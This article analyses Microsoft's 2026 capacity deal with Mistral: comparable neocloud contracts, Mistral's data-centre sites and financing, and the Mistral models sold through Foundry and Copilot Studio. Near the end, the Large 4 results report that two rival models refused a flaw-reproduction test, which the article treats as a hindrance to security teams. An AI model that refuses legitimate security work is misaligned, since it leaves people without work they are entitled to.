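Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, announced in September 2025 that Microsoft would pay it about $17.4 billion through 2031 for dedicated GPU capacity at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. Microsoft could buy more capacity, raising the total to $19.4 billion. Microsoft had also already agreed to rent GPUs in Europe before its agreement with Mistral. In the same month as the Nebius announcement, it agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over roughly five years for capacity in Narvik, Norway, from a venture between the British neocloud Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker.

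The contract with IREN, an Australian company that started out mining bitcoin, is the most useful for comparison. IREN announced the five-year contract in November 2025 and valued it at about $9.7 billion. Microsoft would use Nvidia GB300 GPUs, from the generation before Vera Rubin, in Texas data centres with 200 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. IREN would deliver the GPUs in stages during 2026, and Reuters reported at the time that Microsoft could terminate the contract if IREN missed its delivery dates.

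Microsoft also agreed to pay IREN 20% in advance, or about $1.9 billion. IREN planned to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, so the advance would cover about a third of that. If Mistral's contract has a similar clause, "fund" would fairly describe part of it.

Nebius and IREN disclosed these details because they are listed companies and contracts of this size matter greatly to their shareholders. Mistral is privately owned and has no duty to disclose such details. Microsoft is listed, but the sum is too small relative to its business for investors to need them.

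### What a few billion dollars might buy

The IREN contract, at $9.7 billion for 200 megawatts over five years, gives a rough price of $9.7 million per megawatt per year. The table shows how much capacity Microsoft could get from Mistral at that price.

| Length of contract | For $2 billion | For $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 MW | 172 MW |
| 5 years | 41 MW | 103 MW |
| 7 years | 29 MW | 74 MW |

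At IREN's price, $2 billion over five years would pay for about a fifth of the 200 megawatts Mistral aims to have by the end of 2027, and $5 billion would pay for half. $5 billion over three years would pay for 86%, which is hard to reconcile with a statement that Microsoft will use "part" of what Mistral builds, unless the contract also covers sites that open later. These figures illustrate the scale and are not estimates of the actual contract, whose value and length are unknown.

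The number of GPUs gives another check. Mistral's older cluster draws about 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, and newer chips tend to need more. If each Vera Rubin GPU needed 4 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment, 41 megawatts would power about 10,000 of them and 103 megawatts about 26,000. Microsoft and Mistral wrote "thousands" for the whole expansion, while Microsoft and Lambda had announced "tens of thousands". This suggests the lower end of the range, or a higher price per megawatt. But "thousands" is imprecise and may describe only the first deliveries.

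The price in Europe is likely to be different, most obviously because of the hardware. Dell equipment accounts for about 60% of the value of IREN's contract, and Vera Rubin systems will probably cost more per megawatt than the GB300 systems in Texas. Component prices also rose in 2026, and higher memory and storage costs reportedly added to Microsoft's spending.

Electricity prices make only a small difference. A one-megawatt load running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. If power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour in Europe than in Texas, the extra cost would be about $440,000 a year, or less than 5% of IREN's price. Cooling would add somewhat to this.

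Borrowing costs could make a larger difference, because the supplier has to pay for the GPUs years before it has collected all the rent. The price also depends on whether it covers only powered machines or also networking, storage and engineers to keep everything running. A large advance payment should lower the price, and a right to leave early should raise it.

Even Microsoft's American contracts differ in price per megawatt. Nebius designed the Vineland site for up to 300 megawatts. If Microsoft takes all of it for five years, it will pay about $11.6 million per megawatt per year, 20% more than it pays IREN. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 34 megawatts from Mistral for five years, compared with 41 at IREN's price.

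## How Mistral builds and finances the data centres

Mistral buys GPUs and installs them in halls it rents from other companies, which also supply the electricity and cooling. This arrangement is known as colocation. Mistral has announced three such sites, two south of Paris and one in Sweden. It is also a partner in a much larger campus planned for the Paris region.

Renting halls is faster than building them and leaves Mistral more money for GPUs, but it makes Mistral dependent on the landlords' schedules as well as Nvidia's.

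| | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Les Ulis, France | Borlänge, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Eclairion | Digital Realty | EcoDataCenter |
| Power for Mistral | 44 MW | 10 MW | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia chips | GB200 and 13,800 GB300 | Not disclosed | Vera Rubin |
| Planned opening | Summer 2025; GB300s by June 2026 | July to September 2026 | 2027 |
| Present state | In use since early 2026; full GB300 start unconfirmed | Opening unconfirmed | Under construction |

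### Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral's oldest site is about 40 kilometres south of Paris. Its landlord, Eclairion, offers up to 60 megawatts there in separate modular data centres on a four-hectare plot, according to DCD's *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*. The investment firm Tikehau Capital has put €160 million into Eclairion.

The site opened late. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) reported that Eclairion and Fluidstack, a London cloud company, would deliver a 40-megawatt machine with 18,000 GPUs in 2025. According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first racks of GB200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, arrived in July 2025. They were doing production work by February 2026, and the first outside customers came in March. Getting the hardware to work properly took manual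 labour, which Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, described as "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026).

Mistral also changed its plans for the GPUs. In April 2025 it intended to get 18,000 GB200s from Scaleway, a French cloud provider, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). A year later it borrowed $830 million to help buy 13,800 of the newer GB300s, and aimed to start running them by the end of June 2026.

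Some GB300s had already arrived in December 2025, and Mistral's cloud page lists them among its GPUs. But the page's timeline stops in March 2026, so it does not show when the full order went into service. In June, NVIDIA still described the data centre as one that Mistral "is building".

#### Is 44 megawatts one site or Mistral's total?

When Mistral took out the loan, 44 megawatts was probably both the company's total powered capacity and the capacity of its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, wrote that the GB300s would bring Mistral's powered capacity to 44 megawatts, and NVIDIA gives the same figure for the data centre. The two descriptions agree because Mistral had no other data centre of its own in service at the time.

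The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* lists a 44-megawatt facility and, separately, a 40-megawatt cluster at Eclairion. Their combined 84 megawatts would be more than Eclairion's whole site can supply, so the two entries are almost certainly the same site.

The number of GPUs is also unclear. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that 18,000 GB200s were already running. If Mistral had added 13,800 GB300s to them, all 31,800 GPUs would have to share 44 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each, about half what each GPU in the Large 4 training cluster uses.

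A year earlier, NVIDIA had announced 18,000 Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs combined. The GB300 is a Blackwell Ultra product, so subtracting the 13,800 GB300s leaves about 4,200 GB200s. That is close to the 3,800 GPUs on which Mistral trained Large 4, using 10 megawatts. The GB300s would then have the other 34 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts each, almost the same as in the training cluster. Mistral has not published this breakdown, but it fits the known figures much better than adding the two counts to get 31,800 GPUs.

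### Les Ulis

Mistral's second French site has two names, so it is easy to count twice. Digital Realty (2026), a data-centre company listed in New York, announced that it would host 10 megawatts for Mistral at its Paris South campus. Mistral calls the site Les Ulis, after the town. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) places the 10 megawatts at the Paris South campus in Les Ulis.

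Mistral will use this site only for inference. Digital Realty's campus suits that purpose because it has direct network connections to many companies, which shortens the wait for an answer. Training can be done almost anywhere with enough power because no user is waiting for it.

Neither company has named the chips. Mistral's cloud page lists B300s, another Blackwell Ultra product, but gives no location for them. They may be at Les Ulis. According to Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), the site was to open in the third quarter of 2026. If it opened on schedule, Mistral had about 54 megawatts in France by the end of September.

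### Borlänge and the Vera Rubin systems

The Swedish project is the only one of the three for which Mistral has announced Vera Rubin GPUs, the type that Microsoft and Mistral named in July. EcoDataCenter will design, build and run the data centre at Borlänge, and Mistral will install its computers there (EcoDataCenter, 2026). The two companies described the project as a €1.2 billion investment and plan to open the data centre in 2027.

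The companies have not said how much power Mistral will get. EcoDataCenter broke ground on the campus in September 2025 and plans 250 megawatts in the first phase, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026), but other tenants may take much of that. Mensch has put the cost of compute at about $50 million per megawatt, The Next Web reported. At that rate, the deal's €1.2 billion ($1.42 billion) would pay for roughly 28 megawatts.

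#### What a Vera Rubin system is

Nvidia named the system after the American astronomer Vera Rubin. The main version, the NVL72, is a rack about the size of a large wardrobe. It holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The CPUs prepare data for the GPUs and direct their work.

Fast links inside the rack let the GPUs work on one model together. Large 4 needs this because its trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes four just to hold the model, and more to serve many users at once.

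Because it packs so many chips together, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws roughly 200 kilowatts at full load, depending on how the operator configures it. A GB300 rack draws about 140, and a rack of ordinary business servers often less than 10. An older hall therefore needs heavier power distribution to each rack, stronger floors and pipes for liquid cooling before a company can install Vera Rubin racks, even if the building as a whole has enough electricity.

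Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. To remove 200 kilowatts with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to push about 17 cubic metres of air through the rack every second. Water that warms by the same amount would need to flow at about five litres a second. The NVL72 therefore uses liquid cooling throughout, with cold plates directly on the chips.

Nvidia designed the system to work with water as warm as 45°C. In a climate like Borlänge's, outdoor air can cool the returning water almost all year, so the operator rarely needs refrigeration. A data centre that uses less of its power for cooling can run more GPUs on the same grid connection.

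Each Rubin GPU probably needs 3 to 4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. If Mistral has 28 megawatts at Borlänge, it could run about 7,000 to 9,000 of them there, which would match the "thousands" in Microsoft and Mistral's joint statement. Much of Microsoft's capacity may therefore end up at Borlänge, although the companies have not confirmed this and Dastin placed the data centres in France.

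Nvidia says Foxconn will manufacture the racks in the Czech Republic and the French computer maker Bull will assemble and test them in Angers. Nvidia still supplies the GPUs, and if they are late, the hall at Borlänge will earn no revenue until they arrive, even if the building is finished.

### From 54 megawatts to a gigawatt

Mistral wants 200 megawatts of data centre capacity across Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Starting from at most 54 megawatts in September 2026, it has to almost quadruple its capacity in about 15 months and then expand it as much as fivefold in three years.

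The three announced sites are not enough for the 2027 target. If Borlänge provides 28 megawatts, they will total about 82 megawatts. Mistral could take more space at Borlänge or get the rest from Campus IA, a project it shares with the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and Nvidia.

Campus IA would be at Fouju, south-east of Paris, and could eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts. Its backers signed a fast-track connection agreement with RTE (2026), which runs France's high-voltage grid. RTE is to provide 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. These dates are close to Mistral's own, so if Mistral is relying on the campus, even a short delay could make it miss its 2027 target. The Next Web gives 2028 as a possible start, which would be too late for that target. The partners have not said how much of the campus Mistral will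 use.

Mistral's wording may give it some flexibility in meeting its capacity targets. When it announced the loan in March, it said it aimed to "secure" 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. A signed lease or a reserved grid connection might count as secured capacity well before any GPU runs on it. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gives the 2030 target as "up to" a gigawatt, although Mistral's cloud page gives it as simply 1 gigawatt.

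In August, Mistral said it would explore using data centres owned by the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, but only to serve local demand. Capacity in Saudi Arabia would presumably not count towards either figure.

The remaining 146 megawatts needed for 2027 would cost $7.3 billion at Mensch's price. Mistral would not have to pay all of this, because its landlords finance the buildings. The equipment for IREN's contract with Microsoft cost about $29 million per megawatt, and at that price Mistral's share would be $4.2 billion. Going from 54 megawatts to a gigawatt would cost between $27 billion and $47 billion at the same two prices. Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion ($6.6 billion) in total from share sales, and has spent part of that on research and salaries.

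### From shares to bank debt

Mistral first financed its growth by selling shares. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML led the round, and Nvidia, already a shareholder, joined it. The valuation included the new money, so the round's investors received about 14.5% of the company.

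In March 2026 Mistral borrowed about $830 million from BNP Paribas, Bpifrance, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis for the GB300s at Bruyères-le-Châtel. If it had raised the same amount by selling shares at the September valuation, its existing owners would have given up about 6% of the company. Selling shares is an expensive way to pay for machines that lose value within a few years, because the new shareholders keep their stake long after the machines are gone.

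The loan has "limited recourse", which means the banks rely mainly on the GPUs and the income from them for repayment, and have only restricted claims on the rest of Mistral. In an ordinary company loan, the banks can claim against everything the borrower owns. Limited recourse makes Mistral's other business safer, but the banks have to examine much more carefully who will pay to use the GPUs. Linklaters called the loan the first such financing of GPUs in Europe.

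Nvidia is apparently one of those users. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, says the site's computing capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia". Nvidia would then be the seller of the GPUs, a shareholder in the company that bought them and a user of the data centre. Gide does not say how much capacity Nvidia gets or what it pays.

About $720 million of the loan is in dollars and €94 million is in euros. Mistral earns most of its revenue in Europe, so a stronger dollar could make the debt harder to repay. The lawyers on both sides also worked on hedging, which usually means contracts that fix an exchange rate or an interest rate in advance.

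### The European Investment Bank's proposed €1 billion

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, is considering a larger loan. Its *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) describes a project of about €3 billion for GPU capacity in France and Sweden, of which the EIB might provide €1 billion. The document does not say where the other €2 billion would come from.

The EIB was still appraising the project when it published the proposal on 2 July 2026, so Mistral did not yet have the money. During appraisal, EIB staff examine the plan and negotiate terms, and the EIB's board has to approve the loan before anyone can sign it. The EIB describes the published amounts as indicative.

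At $29 million to $50 million per megawatt, €3 billion would pay for roughly 70 to 120 megawatts. The whole project could therefore cover between half and four-fifths of the gap to the 2027 target.

The EIB justifies stepping in by saying that European companies have invested too little in AI computing because the initial cost is high, future demand is uncertain and nobody knows how long the equipment will remain economically useful. Lenders have the same worries, but a public bank can accept more of these risks than a commercial one. A contract with a large customer reduces the uncertainty about demand, and Microsoft and Mistral announced such a contract less than three weeks after the EIB published its proposal.

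### Why a committed customer makes borrowing easier

A simple example shows how a customer like Microsoft makes a difference to a bank. The figures are invented and do not come from Mistral's loans or contracts.

Suppose Mistral borrows €1 billion at 7% interest and repays it in five equal annual payments. Each payment is

€1,000 million × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) ≈ €244 million.

Suppose also that customers have signed contracts that leave Mistral €350 million a year after paying for electricity, rent and staff. Lenders divide this cash by the annual payment to get the debt service coverage ratio, which here is 350 ÷ 244, or 1.43. If the ratio is above 1, Mistral can pay the bank out of the project's income.

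| Illustrative case | Cash per year | Loan payment per year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers pay as agreed | €350 million | €244 million | 1.43 |
| Mistral loses a third of the cash | €233 million | €244 million | 0.96 |
| Machines start six months late (first year) | €175 million | €244 million | 0.72 |
| Interest is 9% instead of 7% | €350 million | €257 million | 1.36 |
| Loan lasts four years instead of five | €350 million | €295 million | 1.19 |

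If one customer provided a third of the cash and then left, Mistral would be €11 million short every year and would have to find another customer or use money from the rest of its business. A firm contract with a wealthy customer makes this much less likely, and few companies are more able to pay their bills than Microsoft.

The bank can therefore accept a smaller safety margin. Suppose it requires coverage of 1.3 when the income comes from a firm contract with Microsoft, but 2.0 when it comes from customers who rent by the hour and can leave at any time. With €350 million a year, Mistral could borrow about €1.1 billion in the first case and €720 million in the second. The contract adds almost €400 million to what Mistral can borrow against the same GPUs and expected income.

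The Microsoft agreement can therefore speed up Mistral's financing, as the company told AFP, even if Microsoft hands over no money in advance.

The contract only helps if it runs for as long as Mistral is repaying the loan. If Microsoft's commitment lasted three years and the loan five, Mistral would still owe €441 million when Microsoft was free to leave. It would have to earn that money by renting out three-year-old GPUs, probably in competition with machines that do far more work for the same electricity. Lenders can avoid this by insisting on a shorter loan, but the table shows that repaying in four years reduces the coverage more than a two-percentage-point rise in the interest rate does.

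Delay is the most severe case in the table, and Bruyères-le-Châtel shows that it is a real risk. Lenders usually allow for some delay by postponing the first repayments until the machines are running, but interest still accrues and the GPUs get older even if they haven't been installed.

A large customer also creates a risk. The more of the €350 million that comes from Microsoft, the more Mistral and its banks depend on Microsoft renewing its contract. Several customers whose contracts end at different times would be safer.

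### European Compute Units

Mistral introduced European Compute Units (ECUs) on 11 August 2026, three weeks after the Microsoft announcement. With an ECU, a customer commits to several years of spending in return for access to capacity that Mistral will build. Mistral can combine these commitments and show them to lenders, much as it can show them Microsoft's contract. One customer's need may be too small to justify a new data centre, but the needs of several together may be enough.

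The first buyers are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. According to The Next Web, Lacroix said they commit for about five years and cannot leave early. The loan in the example above is the same length, so an ECU could cover the whole repayment period if the machines were ready when repayment began.

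Buyers can spend their units on any product that runs on Mistral Compute, such as reserved GPUs or access to finished models, and they do not have to decide exactly which at the start. This helps a company like CMA CGM, which is unlikely to know what AI it will need in 2030. But it makes planning harder for Mistral, because training and inference customers may want different machines in different places.

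Mistral has not published the price of a unit, how much capacity a unit represents or the delivery dates, and it has not said whether buyers pay anything before the capacity exists. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the five commitments would support a loan of €100 million or €2 billion.

The five commitments are also weaker evidence of demand than orders from unconnected companies would be. ASML was Mistral's largest shareholder in May 2026, so it has a reason besides its own need for compute to help Mistral grow. Caisse des Dépôts is one of the two main owners of Bpifrance, which is both a shareholder in Mistral and a lender to it. A bank will care more about whether these customers pay than why they signed, but their commitments are not good evidence that hundreds of other European companies will sign on the same terms.

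### The September 2026 share sale

Samsung Electronics, the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund jointly led Mistral's €3 billion funding round. The European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

Pulse 2.0's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion Series D At More Than €21 Billion Valuation* does not list Microsoft among the existing shareholders who took part. The list may leave out some small investors, but Mistral would have had little reason to omit such a well-known one. The new shares made up about a seventh of the company, so Microsoft's percentage stake shrank by about the same proportion.

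Lenders generally want shareholders to put up part of a project's money, because shareholders lose theirs first if it fails, so the new money lets Mistral borrow more. If Mistral put the whole €3 billion into computing capacity and banks lent another €7 billion, it would have €10 billion ($11.4 billion) to spend. At Mensch's price, that would buy about 230 megawatts, more than enough for the 2027 target but far short of a gigawatt. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral on the sale, says the company also intends to spend the money on research and expansion abroad, so the actual sum will be smaller.

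#### Companies with several roles

After a year of fundraising, many of the companies that finance Mistral also buy from it or sell to it.

| Company | Shareholder | Lender | Customer | Supplier or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Yes | | Yes | |
| Nvidia | Yes | | Apparently, at Bruyères-le-Châtel | GPUs; Campus IA |
| BNP Paribas | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Bpifrance | Yes | Yes | | Campus IA |
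| HSBC | | Yes | Yes | |
| Microsoft | Yes, a small stake | | Yes | Azure; sells Mistral's models |

Some overlap is normal and can help. BNP Paribas has used Mistral's models since 2023 and presumably understands the business better than a bank that has only seen its accounts. A customer that owns shares in Mistral may also be more patient if a data centre opens late, because cancelling would damage its investment.

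These companies could all pull back at the same time. Nvidia is the clearest example. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer GPUs, its shares in Mistral would lose value and it would need less of the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral could then lose Nvidia as a customer just when Nvidia, its main supplier, was least willing to invest more. A lender that treated Nvidia's investment and its purchases of capacity as separate sources of support would underestimate the risk.

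## The Mistral models Microsoft sells

Besides buying capacity from Mistral, Microsoft sells many of its models. Microsoft's *Mistral*, an overview in the Foundry catalogue, listed 17 of them in August 2026, including the two from the July announcement, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4. Some of what the companies announced on 21 July was already on sale. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that customers could get OCR 4 through Foundry and Amazon's SageMaker. By then, Microsoft was also letting customers try Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio.

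### Medium 3.5

Mistral released Medium 3.5 on 29 April 2026. It combines abilities that Mistral had split between a general model, a reasoning model called Magistral and a coding model called Devstral. Developers can set the reasoning effort for each request, so the same model can answer a simple question quickly or spend longer on a difficult one.

The model has 128 billion parameters and is "dense", meaning it uses all of them for every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). It accepts text and images, produces text, and supports more than 40 languages.

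Its context window, the amount of material it can work with at once, is 256,000 tokens, or about 190,000 English words. Microsoft's Foundry catalogue page, *mistral-medium-3-5*, gives that figure in its description but 128,000 in its summary of key facts, which also limits each answer to 4,096 tokens. Microsoft lists the same answer limit for every Mistral model whose limits it gives, so it may be a catalogue default. A customer with long contracts to analyse should test the limits first.

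A long context is expensive because the model keeps intermediate results for every token. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives the dimensions needed to estimate the memory: 88 layers, each with eight sets of stored "keys" and "values", which work out at 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token takes

88 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 ≈ 360,000 bytes.

A full window therefore takes about 94 gigabytes of memory for each user, on top of about 128 gigabytes for the model at one byte per parameter. Limiting the window to 128,000 tokens would halve the memory per user.

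#### The licence

Anyone can download Medium 3.5, but large companies cannot use it for free. Mistral releases it under a "Modified MIT" licence. The ordinary MIT licence lets people use, change and sell software with almost no conditions. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* for the earlier Devstral 2 withholds all of those rights from companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month.

LLM Reference's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives the same monthly limit for the newer model, while NVIDIA calls it an annual limit. The monthly limit is more likely to be correct because it matches Mistral's earlier wording. Under that limit, the model would be free for a company with revenue of $100 million a year, but under an annual limit it would not.

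Airbus or HSBC would exceed either limit and need a separate agreement. NVIDIA (2026) tells companies that want to deploy the model themselves to contact Mistral. This weakens the argument that nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model, because a large company can keep its copy but its right to use it depends on a contract.

Foundry also offers the older Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue limit. A large company that wants weights it can use without Mistral's permission may therefore prefer the older model.

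#### Price and test results

Microsoft and Mistral did not include prices in their July statement. LLM Reference compared three sellers of Medium 3.5 and found that Mistral's own platform, Studio, was the cheapest. Foundry customers can generally pay per token or reserve capacity.

The main performance figures are Mistral's own. Mistral reported a score of 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the model has to change a program's code so that a set of tests passes. It also reported 91.4% on τ³-Telecom, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated customer and using software tools while following company rules.

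Scores on both tests depend on the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the software through which the model works, so a customer with a different set-up may not get the same success rate. Mistral's comparison dates from April, and the Claude models in its chart are Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

The Decoder noted that Medium 3.5 trailed Claude badly in the same chart on the banking version of the customer-service test. Financial services is one of the regulated industries that Microsoft and Mistral named in July, so a bank should not rely on the telecom score.

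### OCR 4

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into text that a computer can search and process. OCR 4 also records the layout by drawing a box around each block on the page and labeling it as a title, table, signature or something else. It gives confidence scores for each word and page, supports 170 languages, and accepts PDF, Word, PowerPoint and OpenDocument files.

In its launch post, Mistral describes OCR 4 as small but does not give the number of parameters or offer a public download. Companies that want to run the model on their own machines have to arrange this with Mistral.

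On Mistral's own service, OCR 4 costs $4 per 1,000 pages, or $2 if the customer submits pages in batches and can wait for the results. Document AI, which uses OCR 4 and then arranges the text into fields the customer chooses, costs $5 per 1,000 pages. Microsoft's prices may differ.

In Mistral's most useful test, independent annotators compared OCR 4's output with a competitor's on more than 600 business documents in at least 12 languages. They did not know which output was which, and preferred OCR 4 in 72% of cases on average. Mistral organised the test and chose the competitors, but blinding made it harder to favour one product.

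OCR 4 also scored 85.20 on the public OlmOCRBench, the highest of the models Mistral tested, and 93.07 on OmniDocBench. Mistral ran the competing models itself and treats all these scores as only a rough guide. When it examined the errors counted against OCR 4, it found that many came from faults in the benchmarks. Some reference answers contained typing mistakes, and the scoring marked some equations wrong because OCR 4 had written the same formula in different code. Mistral has an interest in finding such faults, but they are common enough in document tests to make its explanation credible.

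Rogo, a financial research company, tested OCR 4 on documents full of charts and figures and reported that it matched the accuracy of leading competitors at about an eighth of the cost. Rogo is a Mistral customer, and Mistral published its comments, so this is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

### From a scanned invoice to a payment

Suppose a company receives a scanned invoice for €1,000 plus 20% VAT, a total of €1,200. It could process the invoice as follows.

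1. The company's software sends the scan to OCR 4, which returns the text, the position and type of each block, and the confidence scores.
2. The software also sends a schema, a list of the fields it wants, such as supplier, invoice number, VAT, total and bank account. Document AI passes the extracted text to a small language model, which fills in the fields and returns them as JSON, a standard format for structured data.
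3. Ordinary software checks the result. If OCR 4 has read the total as €7,200, the net amount and VAT no longer add up to it. The software sends the invoice to an employee and uses the box coordinates to highlight the figure on the scan.
4. If the figures are consistent, an agent running on Medium 3.5 receives the data. It asks for the matching purchase order by producing a "function call", a structured request that the company's software carries out.
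5. The agent compares the order with the invoice and requests a payment. The company's software checks whether the agent has permission and, above a certain amount, asks an employee to approve it.

The schema ensures that the total arrives in the right field, but the number could still be wrong. An attacker could also send a legible invoice with a false bank account, which OCR 4 would copy accurately, so the company has to check the account against its own supplier records. Mistral advises against using OCR 4 to make high-stakes financial decisions.

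At Mistral's prices, extracting data from 100,000 one-page invoices a month would cost $500, not counting the cost of the agent. If 5% of the invoices each needed two minutes of an employee's time, employees would spend about 167 hours a month checking them, so a more accurate document reader could be worth twice the price.

### How customers get the models from Microsoft

Microsoft itself runs Foundry's Mistral models on Azure, but when users picked Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio in June 2026, their requests went to servers run by Mistral.

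| | OCR 4 in Foundry | Medium 3.5 in Foundry | Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Microsoft | Microsoft | Mistral, as of June 2026 |
| Who bills the customer | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, for use of the agent |
| Where processing happens | Depends on deployment type | Depends on deployment type | In region for the EU; possibly elsewhere for others |
| Release status in mid-2026 | Conflicting listings | Preview | Experimental |

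#### Foundry

Microsoft labels both models "Direct from Azure". Microsoft's *mistral-document-ai-2512*, which covers an earlier document model, explains that customers buy such a model through Azure under one licence and receive one bill. They can also get support from Microsoft without a separate contract with Mistral.

The location of the processing depends on the type of deployment. Microsoft offers three in Foundry:

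- With a global deployment, Azure can process requests in any region where it runs the model.
- With a data-zone deployment, processing stays in either the EU or the US.
- With a regional deployment, it stays in the region the customer selected.

Stored data remains in the chosen part of the world in all three cases. Microsoft does not offer every model with every type, and the July statement did not specify which types apply to Medium 3.5 and OCR 4.

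Azure can process requests outside Europe even when a model has a European server address. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude models in Foundry had a Swedish address but used global deployment, so Azure could process requests anywhere. A practitioner on Reddit wrote that a large Dutch bank had banned them for this reason. A French model could raise the same problem if Microsoft offered it only through global deployment.

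Medium 3.5 was in preview during the summer, which generally means limited guarantees and features that may still change. The status of OCR 4 is less clear because Microsoft's *mistral-ocr-4-0* listed it as generally available in July, but Microsoft's overview of Mistral models still listed it as in preview in August.

#### Copilot Studio

Microsoft's *Mistral joins Copilot Studio's growing lineup of model providers* introduced Medium 3.5 as an experimental model and recommended it only for testing. Administrators had to allow it in two control panels before anyone could use it.

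Microsoft promoted the model to EU customers as a way to keep processing in their region without the work of adding a new supplier. But according to Microsoft's *Connect to Mistral's AI models*, customers shared their data with Mistral under Mistral's terms. Microsoft's promises on data location, auditing and service levels did not apply, and neither did its commitment to defend customers in copyright claims over AI output. Customers would therefore still have to review Mistral's contract.

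Microsoft required administrators to turn on a setting that allowed data to move across regions before they could use any experimental model. A company whose internal rules banned that setting could not use Medium 3.5, even though Microsoft's regional table did not indicate that the company's data would leave the EU.

Unlike Mistral, Anthropic was a Microsoft subprocessor, a supplier that handles data under Microsoft's contractual supervision, but Claude requests from Europe could leave the region. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat was already generally available with processing in Europe. Mistral therefore had a regional advantage over Anthropic but not OpenAI in Copilot Studio.

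These terms date from June. The July statement did not announce that Microsoft had taken over the hosting or that Medium 3.5 was ready for production use.

### Mistral Large 4

Large 4 is Mistral's strongest model but is not one of the two in the July agreement. Mistral released the model's weights for download on 29 October 2026 (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026), about three weeks after opening the preview.

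Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into separate parts and sends each token through a few of them. As a rough rule, each active parameter requires two calculations per token, so Large 4 needs about 98 billion calculations per token and Medium 3.5 needs about 256 billion. Large 4 can therefore be cheaper to run per token if it has enough users, although it takes about eight times as much memory.

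Mistral refined the model by having it attempt tasks and learn from the results. It ran tens of thousands of attempts in parallel, some with access to a search engine or a protected environment for running code. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* that these attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day, of which Mistral used just under half for training.

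#### Results

Most of the evidence on the preview comes from Mistral, but outside organisations carried out several of the tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran the coding tests privately, and Mistral published the scores.

| Test | Large 4 preview | Comparison | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 61.7% | See combined score | Artificial Analysis |
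| SWE-Atlas-QnA, questions about code | 59.4% | See combined score | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | 28.3% | See combined score | Artificial Analysis |
| Combined coding score | 49.8 | Ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |
| Reproducing and patching a software flaw | 82% | Highest of any model | Artificial Analysis |
| Quality of code, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | Claude Opus 5: 4.22; GLM-5.3: 3.60 | Surge AI's annotators, with Mistral |

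The combined coding score is the average of the three tests above it, so good results on the first two make up for a poor one on Terminal-Bench. Large 4 beats several leading Chinese open models overall but, as Deutscher wrote, falls well behind closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on popular coding tests.

The released version scored 41% on Terminal-Bench, up from the preview's 28.3% but about 20 points behind Mythos 5.1. The extra training may explain the improvement, but the test set-up may also have changed.

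In the test that produced the 82% result, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero because they refused to reproduce the flaws, so their scores do not show that they lack the skill. Refusals are still a practical problem for security teams. Large 4 can help these teams confirm that a flaw is real before fixing it, but attackers can also download the model's weights.

#### Does Microsoft offer it?

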